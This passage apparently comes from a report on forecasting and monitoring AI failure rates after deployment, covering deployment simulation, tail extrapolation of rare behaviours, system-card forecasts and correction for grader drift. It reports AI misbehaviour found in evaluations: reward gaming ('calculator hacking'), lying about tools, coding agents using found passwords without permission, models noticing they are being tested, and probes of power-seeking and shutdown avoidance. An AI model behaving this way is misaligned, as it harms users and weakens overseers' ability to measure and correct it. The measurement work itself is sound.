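The simulation scored better than the previous-rate baseline on 11 of 20 failure categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three. The study therefore gives no evidence that the simulation beats the free baseline overall, although 20 categories are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

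The average depends heavily on a few types of failure. The simulation did much worse than the other method on fabricated facts and better by almost as much on lying about tools, so these differences nearly cancel. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, without which the two methods would have been about equal.

An earlier version of the analysis looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20), but it used 74 instead of 267.7 for GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, a copying error that made the baseline look worse. The researchers reported and corrected the mistake. They also corrected an error that had weakened the difficult prompts. After this second correction, the simulation still beat those prompts on 6 of 9 failures (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as a confirmed result because they had already seen the outcomes by then.

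### Knowing when to trust the forecast

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the cases that mattered, where failure rates changed substantially. It was closer than the previous-rate baseline on 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

This split depends on the outcome, which a developer deciding before release doesn't know. By definition, a forecast of "no change" is off by a factor of at least 1.5 on failures that changed that much, and closer on the others. Before release, the developer can see only where the simulated rate differs from the last real rate. Eight of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of those eight the rate then moved in the predicted direction. A large predicted change is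 therefore a good reason to investigate, but a weak basis for promising how the rate will change.

Some of the false signals come from a constant bias, which a developer can partly remove. When GPT-5.2 answered prefixes from its own deployment, its simulated harassment rate was 37.6, but its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, which is about a third below GPT-5.2's real rate but close to GPT-5.2's simulated rate. Applying the simulated change to the real rate gives $56.0 \times 36.5/37.6 \approx 54$, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. For advice on non-violent crime, the same adjustment makes the forecast worse, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

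### An unfaithful environment or different conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people hold different conversations with the new model. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the failure rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for its rate in real use. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits in two:

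$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

Only the conversations differ in the first factor. Both rates in the second factor are for GPT-5.4's own conversations, so the gap between them comes from the environment. The two factors can cancel each other out. If using old conversations doubles the rate and a poor environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

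The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. That is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

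Still, changing conversations had a small effect in just one fairly ordinary upgrade. The prefixes came from December and January and the outcomes from two weeks in March, so the conversations were roughly 6 to 15 weeks old. A new feature that attracted different users could change the conversations much more.

### A moving target within one deployment

The researchers also tracked failure rates from week to week while the same model was in use. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next, although the largest changes tended to come with new models.

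Some of this movement is probably noise. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 200,000 conversations from four weeks, or 50,000 a week. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week, so chance alone could easily produce three cases one week and seven the next. OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation) during deployments, so some of the variation may reflect changes to the product.

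Whatever the cause, it limits what the forecasts can be used to certify. The outcomes for GPT-5.4 cover days 7 to 21 after its release. A forecast that is right for those two weeks has a horizon of three weeks, so a promise about every week of the next three months would need a wider margin. Williams and colleagues used a long window of past conversations to make their forecasts robust to seasonal changes, but concluded afterwards that more recent conversations might have worked better.

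### Forecasts from old public chats

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 used in the LENS experiments. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat prefixes. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure in 64% of comparisons.

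An auditor usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to detect without it. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error on the dishonesty and other misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

An error of 2.44 times is surprisingly small for conversations that are about two years old. A forecast with that error could distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but it could not confirm that a rate will stay below 20 when the forecast is 15. WildChat may work less well for other companies' products because it consists of conversations with OpenAI's models. It also contains little of the tool use that is now common.

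### Failures too rare to appear

According to the retrospective study, the audit in step 4 would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehavior the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so the evidence for the audit is one success, on a fairly common kind of failure.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues had calculated in advance what such a result would show, assuming that the audit detects any kind of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten unknown kinds of failure, the chance of missing any that common is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%. The result therefore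 rules out new kinds of failure above that rate with 95% confidence, if the audit is as sensitive as they assumed.

Far rarer failures can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. Suppose one occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 1 million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million will miss it about nine times out of ten, yet a service with a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. A 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would take about 30 million simulated conversations. A sample of 1 million with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. OpenAI puts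 the practical limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

A developer can learn more from a sample of the same size by choosing conversations in which failures are more likely, then correcting for that choice in the final rate. This doesn't help with failures that depend on a feature the old model lacked, because no old conversation can trigger them.

### Extrapolating from near misses

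Another approach uses information from prompts that haven't yet caused a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that a model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. Two test sets may both show no failures even though the riskiest prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a billion in one set and one in a hundred in the other.

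The method estimates this probability for every prompt in a small test set and looks at how fast the highest values rise as the set grows. It first converts each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which increases with $p$. For many distributions, the theory of extreme values implies that the share of prompts above a high score $x$ follows a straight line on a log scale:

$$\log \Pr(\psi > x) \approx ax + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

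Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. In a deployment with $n$ prompts, they expect the riskiest one to sit at the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting the left side to $\log(1/n)$ and solving for that prompt's probability $Q(n)$ gives

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{1/a},$$

where $C = e^{b/a}$ is a constant. Since $a$ is negative, the right side shrinks as $n$ grows, so the worst probability creeps up toward 1.

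Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-riskiest has a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing a harmful output and the riskiest has a $10^{-4}$ probability. These represent the worst prompt to expect among 100 and among 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts moves the exponent from $-6$ to $-4$, which multiplies it by two-thirds, and the forecast applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase. The exponent is then $-2.67$ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $-1.78$ for the worst of 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%, or one harmful output in 60 tries. This forecast doesn't require any output in the test to have been harmful.

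The forecast is also sensitive to small changes in the riskiest prompt's probability. If that probability were $10^{-4.2}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.9%. Another random set of 1,000 prompts could easily differ by that much.

Jones and colleagues tested the tail method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions from which Anthropic had developed them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. Underestimates can lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the tail method underestimated the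 probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The forecasts' accuracy varied widely around the average error of a factor of 50, which seems too large to be useful for certification. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth, so some of the others must have missed by several orders of magnitude. Most of these experiments also measured the chance of one exact sentence, which is often tiny. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled many complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method also correctly predicted, 75% of the time, when the worst prompt would succeed more often than not.

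It also did well on ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A model's multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

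A high worst case isn't the only danger, because many small risks add up. If each prompt $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ replies is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

If each of 100,000 prompts has only a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. A claim about a catastrophic failure should usually limit this overall chance, since one occurrence may be too many. When Jones and colleagues forecast the overall chance from 1,000 prompts, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

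All of these results assume stationarity, meaning that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The method extrapolates to more prompts, but it doesn't account for changes in the prompts over time. If someone publishes a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) in the second month, the old line no longer describes the incoming prompts. The experiments also reached at most a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, and the forecasts have no prediction interval.

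### What OpenAI has forecast in its system cards

OpenAI now includes deployment simulation in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used recent GPT-5.4 conversations to forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might break the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. The forecast covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower rates in the actual product, where other safeguards can block a bad reply.

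Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. Most of the apparent 85% drop in harassment between the two cards must come from changes in the measurement, because the June card also simulated GPT-5.5 again with the new version of the method and found no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

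The same changes prevented a check of the April forecasts. OpenAI wrote that a fair validation was infeasible because GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts, and that it would prioritize such checks in future cards. It compared GPT-5.5's real conversations with a new simulation of GPT-5.5 on the same traffic, and reported a median error of a factor of 1.2. This is good evidence that the environment had become more faithful, but it doesn't test forecasting because the conversations were already known.

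In the card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5, with two statistically significant changes. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories at once. With ten categories, about one false alarm is expected even if nothing has changed, so either shift could be noise.

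By September the forecasts had moved to coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of how the new model would behave as a coding agent for OpenAI's employees, but gives no such forecast for disallowed content in ChatGPT. Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and contact servers. A developer can't let an untested model do that on live systems, so OpenAI has another AI model make up the tools' responses. In the earlier tests by Williams and colleagues, a judge who saw one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the tool simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 42.6%.

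On 54,218 coding tasks, graders flagged 34 replies from GPT-6 Astra and 73 from GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehavior, such as using a found password without permission. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On a slightly smaller set, they flagged 42 replies from GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, and 66 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

But GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of its simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model wrote that it suspected a test, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This only partly answers the objection, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The card's forecasting section compares simulated models with each other and does not report how accurate the June forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol were.

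## Keeping scores comparable and finding how long they stay valid

OpenAI couldn't check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its measurements. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its graders and datasets keep changing, so readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in older system cards.

School testers met the same problem in 1986, when results from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a regular survey of pupils' skills, seemed to show that reading had become much worse. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that this likely happened because the assessors had reused questions from 1984 but asked them in a different context. The official analysis concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Reading had probably declined only slightly, and by 1988 it was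 back at its 1984 level.

Companies can't always follow this advice, because reviewers leave and suppliers retire grading models. But they can often measure how much such a change shifts the scores and subtract that amount.

### An improvement hidden by a new reviewer

Zhang and Esposito did this for an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. The agent belongs to micro1, whose *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026) lists Esposito as the company's chief economist, so he has an interest in showing that the agent and its evaluation program work. The study still reports unfavorable results, including a rise in critical failures from 2.8% of interviews in March to 6.3% in May.

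The data are 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart, from late March to late August 2026. Human reviewers checked each recording for problems in nine areas, such as delays, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. An index averages the nine results, and Zhang and Esposito report changes in units of its standard deviation. The company released new versions of the agent on April 12, July 16 and July 29.

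Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. This difference was larger than the agent's improvement from March to August, which was 0.53 after adjusting for the reviewers.

The raw scores showed almost none of that improvement. Their trend was 0.002 a month, compared with 0.102 after the adjustment. Between May 9 and August 10, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but B's growing share of the reviews pulled the average down by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13.

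### Why the reviewers have to overlap

The adjustment splits each score $y$ into three parts:

$$y = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the agent's performance in batch $t$, $\gamma_r$ is reviewer $r$'s leniency, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation specific to one interview. If two reviewers score the same batch, $\theta_t$ cancels, and the difference between their averages estimates the difference in their leniency. If one reviewer scores two batches, $\gamma_r$ cancels, and the difference between the batch averages estimates the change in performance. A regression combines all these comparisons.

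Suppose Anna marks the shop assistant's answers in March and finds 8% wrong. In April the assistant improves, and Anna splits the marking with Ben, who is stricter. She finds 6% of her half wrong, and he finds 10% of his half wrong. The overall rate is still 8%, so the improvement doesn't show. But Ben's rate is 4 points above Anna's for the same month, and subtracting those 4 points from his half brings the April rate down to 6%.

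If Ben had marked all of April's answers, the shop would have seen a rise from 8% to 10% and been unable to tell what caused it. Ben might be 4 points stricter than Anna and the assistant 2 points better, or Ben might be just as strict as Anna and the assistant 2 points worse. Having Ben mark more of April's answers wouldn't help. The shop would need Anna to mark some of them, or Ben to mark some from March.

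The shop can compare two reviewers even if they never score the same answers. If Anna shares a batch with Ben, and Ben shares another with Carla, Ben's scores link Anna's to Carla's. But the shop has to hand out the answers at random. If Ben got all the answers to refund questions, which the assistant gets wrong far more often than delivery questions, he would look stricter than he is.

The method also assumes that the gap between two reviewers stays constant. In the nine batches that A and B shared, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more than chance would explain. The adjusted score for any one batch is therefore somewhat unreliable. The trend is more reliable, because B scored lower every time and the gap didn't steadily grow or shrink. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month.

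If A and B had both become more lenient over the summer, the agent would have seemed to improve on either calculation. Zhang and Esposito assume this didn't happen. A company that keeps its recordings can test the assumption by mixing some old ones into each new batch without telling the reviewers which ones are old.

Support tickets give some independent evidence. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Applicants file these tickets, so a shift in the reviewers' standards can't explain the fall.

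Each metric needs its own correction. B scored the agent's delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but the structure of its conversations only 0.13 lower. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A in the same batches. A company that assumed B was stricter on every metric would have corrected the failure rate in the wrong direction.

None of this corrects for changes in who is being interviewed. Interviews for software jobs rose from 17% of the total in March to 27% in May, and from June more applicants came through channels other than referrals. Some of the trend may come from these shifts. That is a problem for an engineer who wants credit for the improvement, but less so for a deployment-time claim, which is about performance with the people who actually use the system.

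### When an AI grader changes version

Many companies now use AI models to score their systems' outputs, and a new version of a grader is in effect a new reviewer. Many-facet Rasch models, long used in educational testing, estimate each rater's severity and each task's difficulty together. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to AI graders.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's, yet all 12 models' grades correlated about equally well with human grades (0.47 to 0.56). A correlation stays the same if a grader takes 100 points off every essay, so a company that checks only correlations can't detect a change in strictness.

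Sunkavalli also compared five older graders with their successors on the same essays. Every change was too large to be due to chance:

| Old grader | New grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

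A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between grading two year groups would have reported a collapse in writing skills even if the essays were equally good. It also could not have guessed how to correct the scores, because two of the five new versions were more lenient and three were stricter.

To correct for this, the company has both versions of the grader score a fixed set of outputs, called anchors, and subtracts the average difference from the new scores. With 100 anchor essays, this removed the spurious 133-point drop almost exactly on average, and a single correction had a standard error of 6.6 points. A check with 20 essays would detect each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100.

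The old version has to score the anchors before it becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade a set in English.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) adds human grades for the anchors and has the current AI grader rescore them repeatedly while the product is in use. A change in the product can't affect these old outputs, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. In a test that replaced one Gemini grader with another, the method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs.

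Subtracting a constant works only if the new version shifts all scores by about the same amount. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open models as graders of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on weak, average and strong proposals, so a constant corrects the average fairly well. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so any constant that reduced the error for one group would increase it for the other. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which leaves almost no variation in its scores to correct.

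Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 scores before a company adopts a new grader. If most of the scores are identical, the company should reject the new grader. If the ranking changes by more than it does when the same grader scores the outputs twice, the company should keep the old grader or have the new one rescore the old outputs. It should subtract a correction only if the ranking changes by no more than that.

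They set the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the trial needs more testing. It did correctly indicate that a correction would help after a later switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Before the correction, the two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed the cut-off in 33% of cases; afterwards, they disagreed in 19%. That may be good enough for a claim about an average score. If the shop's claim is about the share of answers that fail, the shop would do better to have the new grader rescore the old answers, which is much easier with an AI grader than with Anna or Ben.

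### Separating movement from noise

Even with a constant standard, scores vary from batch to batch, partly because each batch is only a sample and partly because performance really changes. Zhang and Esposito separate the two with the local-level model, which treats performance as a hidden state that takes a random step every week. Each batch average $\bar{y}_t$, adjusted for the reviewers, is a noisy reading of that state:

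$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t, \qquad \bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \nu_t.$$

The step $\eta_t$ has mean zero and variance $q$, the drift rate. The reading error $\nu_t$ has variance $R$. *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates* (2024) sets out the standard version, in which the steps and errors are normally distributed and independent of one another. The batches don't have to be evenly spaced, because the variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time. *Continuous-time state-space methods for delta-O-18 and delta-C-13* (2024) uses this property for irregularly spaced isotope measurements. For the interviewing agent, the movement over three weeks has variance $3q$.

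Scores for individual interviews have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the average of 300 interviews has a standard error of $0.89/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.05$. If the agent had never changed, the adjusted batch averages would have differed by roughly that much. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent's actual movement across batches had a standard deviation of 0.20. Their estimate of $q$ is the value that makes the observed changes most probable.

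Over all 14 batches, the weekly step has an estimated standard deviation of 0.075. Leaving out the three gaps between batches that contain a release raises the estimate to 0.086, so most of the movement happened without a release. A forecast for a period without releases should use 0.086, which gives $q = 0.086^2 \approx 0.0074$. The company can test again whenever it releases a new version.

Now suppose the company stops testing after batch $T$. After $h$ more weeks, performance will be

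$$\theta_{T+h} = \theta_T + \eta_T + \eta_{T+1} + \dots + \eta_{T+h-1}.$$

The company knows $\theta_T$ only with some error, whose variance is $P$. Each of the $h$ steps adds another $q$. Since the error and the steps are independent, their variances add up:

$$\text{forecast variance} = P + qh.$$

The study reports a forecast standard deviation of 0.18 after four weeks, 0.25 after eight and 0.30 after twelve. The four-week figure implies $P \approx 0.18^2 - 4 \times 0.0074 \approx 0.003$. The forecast stays at the last estimated level because the random steps average zero, whereas a model with a trend would extrapolate the agent's improvement.

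This variance describes true performance. For a prediction interval around the average of a future batch, it becomes $P + qh + R$.

### The validity period

A test result stops being useful once performance could easily have changed by an amount that matters, which we can call $D$. The validity period is the time until the forecast standard deviation reaches $D$. Setting $P + qh = D^2$ and solving for $h$ gives

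$$h = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}.$$

Zhang and Esposito use $D = 0.20$, the change in the index around the April release, which was the largest for any release. The result is

$$h = \frac{0.04 - 0.003}{0.0074} = 5 \text{ weeks.}$$

The validity period depends heavily on $D$. It would be about one week for a company that cares about changes of 0.10, and 21 weeks for one that can tolerate 0.40. If $D^2$ is smaller than $P$, the test was too imprecise from the start, and the company needs more recordings in each batch.

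Five weeks is also too long for a promise with high confidence. At the end of the validity period, there is roughly a one in three chance that performance differs from the last estimate by more than $D$. To be 95% confident that it doesn't, the company needs 1.96 standard deviations to fit within $D$:

$$h = \frac{D^2/1.96^2 - P}{q} \approx \frac{0.0104 - 0.003}{0.0074} = 1 \text{ week.}$$

If the claim only rules out a decline of more than $D$, 1.645 replaces 1.96 and the horizon is about a week and a half.

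The drift rate is also very uncertain, because 14 batches are too few to estimate a variance well. The 95% interval for the weekly movement runs from 0.041 to 0.180. The formula divides by the square of the weekly movement, so the study's interval for the validity period runs from 1 to 21 weeks. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also suggests that some agents may need a new certification every few weeks, but it's a conceptual paper and doesn't measure a drift rate.

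### Performance that moves in jumps

All of this assumes many small, independent steps, but the index changed mainly in a few jumps, around the April release, in late May and around the late-July releases. The largest was a rise of 0.34 between the batches of May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the previous release. Nothing in the company's change log explains it. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, a supplier may have updated a model under the same name, or the mix of applicants may have changed.

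Zhang and Esposito re-estimated the drift rate, letting performance jump freely in late May as well as at the releases. The estimated weekly movement fell from 0.086 to zero. They chose late May because they had already seen the jump there, which makes a low estimate more likely. Only eight gaps between batches remained, and the upper limit was still 0.151. Even so, the index looks much more like one that holds steady and occasionally jumps than one that drifts a little every week.

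The validity period then needs a different interpretation. One unexplained jump occurred in the 19 weeks from late March to August 10. If such jumps arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five weeks is

$$1 - e^{-5/19} \approx 23\%.$$

The old result stays accurate until a jump occurs, after which it could be off by 0.3 or more. Keeping the chance of a jump below 5% would again limit the horizon to about one week. This is only a rough guide, because a single jump provides very little information about how often jumps occur. The 95% interval for the chance of a jump within five weeks runs from less than 1% to 77%.

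The jump in May was an improvement, so it wouldn't have broken a promise about minimum performance. But until the company knows the cause, it can't assume the next jump will also be upward.

Critical failures changed more gradually, by about 0.76 percentage points a week between releases, so the local-level model fits them better. However, it can still forecast negative rates when failures are rare. The last full batch had an estimated failure rate of 2.5%, and the forecast standard deviation after four weeks is 1.9 points, which gives a 95% range of −1.2% to 6.2%. Modeling the logarithm of the rate would keep the range above zero. A claim would use the upper end of the range, so a company with a limit of 5% couldn't rely on the August result for even a month.

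A validity period also applies only to what the metric measures. In a test version of the agent, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 in early summer, while the index hardly changed. The reviewers had noticed a problem that the checklist's nine areas didn't cover.

*Auditing a Moving Target* recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. This would catch jumps caused by announced updates, but it would have missed the interviewing agent's jump in May. It would also have missed a change in the audit study. When choosing startups to invest in, one model favored founders from elite universities. A year later, that preference was only about four-fifths as strong, though the model's name hadn't changed. A company should test after every change it knows about, and also on a regular schedule to catch any others.

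### How often to test again

The right schedule depends on what a test costs and how much the company loses by relying on an outdated result. Let $c$ be the cost of one test, $h$ the number of weeks between tests, and $\kappa$ the weekly loss per unit of squared error in the company's estimate of performance. If $\kappa = \$50{,}000$, an error of 0.2 standard deviations costs the company $50{,}000 \times 0.2^2 = \$2{,}000$ a week.

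Drift adds an expected squared error of $qs$ by $s$ weeks after a test, so it averages $qh/2$ over the whole interval. The weekly cost is

$$\frac{c}{h} + \kappa\left(P + \frac{qh}{2}\right).$$

More frequent testing raises the first term and lowers the last. $P$ depends mainly on the size of each batch, so we can treat it as constant. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives $c/h^2 = \kappa q/2$, and the cheapest interval is

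$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}.$$

If a test costs \$1,000, then with the same $\kappa$ and $q = 0.0074$ the result is $\sqrt{2{,}000/370} \approx 2.3$ weeks. Both costs are invented because the study doesn't report what a wrong estimate costs the company. The table leaves out $\kappa P$, which is the same in every row.

| Weeks between tests | Testing, per week | Loss from drift, per week | Total |
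|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$1,000 | \$185 | \$1,185 |
| 2.3 | \$430 | \$430 | \$860 |
| 5 | \$200 | \$925 | \$1,125 |
| 10 | \$100 | \$1,850 | \$1,950 |

Testing only at the end of the five-week validity period would cost about 30% more than the best schedule, because the validity period doesn't depend on costs.

The re-evaluation interval is less sensitive to errors in $q$ than the validity period is, because it depends on the square root of $q$. Over the study's range for the weekly movement, the interval varies from 1.1 to 4.9 weeks, while the validity period varies from 1 to 21 weeks. The interval is also more reliable when performance jumps, because the expected squared change after $s$ weeks is $qs$ whether performance moves a little every week or a lot once in a while, provided the movements average zero and are unrelated to one another. But with rare jumps, most intervals cost the company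 almost nothing and a few are very expensive. A company that couldn't survive an expensive interval should test more often than the formula recommends.

In reality, micro1 spent an average of \$7,806 a month on reviewers' pay, or roughly \$3,000 per batch. At that price and with the same invented loss, the best interval would be about four weeks.

The formula also assumes that the company can act on every result right away. At micro1, results arrived about every two weeks, but the agent in use changed only three times in five months. If repairs have to wait for the next release, more frequent tests will reveal problems earlier but won't stop the losses, unless the company can restore an older version in the meantime. Spending on faster repairs might then help more than spending on extra tests. Alarms on the live system can also reduce the loss, because they can catch a large jump before the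 next batch of tests.

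## Deciding how much past data to average

As the shop keeps testing its assistant, it has to decide how much of the test record to average. Averaging many weeks gives a steady figure but may include results from conditions that no longer hold, while averaging only the most recent weeks gives a current figure based on few cases. OpenAI faced the same choice with the conversations for its simulations.

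If the shop checks 100 answers a week and about 5% are wrong, an average over one week has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Over 16 weeks, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. But if the assistant got worse four weeks ago, three-quarters of the answers in the 16-week average are from before the decline.

### Bias and noise

Han and colleagues put a separate limit on each source of error. Let $\mu_t$ be the true error rate this week, and let $\hat\mu_k$ be the average over the last $k$ weeks, which contain $n_k$ cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

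$$|\hat\mu_k - \mu_t| \le \text{bias}_k + \text{noise}_k,$$

where

$$\text{bias}_k = \max_{j \text{ in the last } k \text{ weeks}} |\mu_j - \mu_t|, \qquad \text{noise}_k = \sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_k}} + \frac{2M\ln(2/\delta)}{3n_k}.$$

The bias term is the largest gap between this week's true rate and the true rate in any week of the window. It never shrinks as the window gets longer. In the noise term, $\sigma_k$ is the typical standard deviation of a single score, and $M$ is the width of the range of possible scores, which is 1 if every answer counts as right or wrong. The noise term generally shrinks as cases accumulate.

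The best window is easy to find if the shop knows how fast the true rate can move. Suppose it moves by at most $\Delta$ a week and the shop checks one answer a week. The bias is then at most $(k-1)\Delta$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

$$(k-1)\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta = \tfrac12 k^{-3/2}$, so the best window is $k = (2\Delta)^{-2/3}$. Both terms are then of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, and Barve and Long showed in 1997 that no method can improve on that order. If performance drifts eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles.

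With 100 checked answers a week, an error rate of 5% and $\Delta = 0.2$ points, the noise (one standard error) is about $2.2/\sqrt{k}$ points. The total is 2.2 points for one week, 1.7 for three weeks and 2.8 for twelve, so three weeks is best. Checking more answers each week would shorten the best window, because each week's estimate would be less noisy.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

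The shop usually doesn't know $\Delta$. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, had already shown how to learn from drifting data without this knowledge. Han and colleagues do it for performance estimates with an adaptive rolling window:

1. Compute the average $\hat\mu_k$ for every window length $k$.
2. Compute a noise allowance for each length, using the standard deviation of the observed scores in place of the unknown $\sigma_k$ and a larger second term to cover the error in that estimate.
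3. Compare each average with the average over every shorter window. Subtract both noise allowances from the difference, and count only what is left as bias. If nothing is left, the estimated bias is zero.
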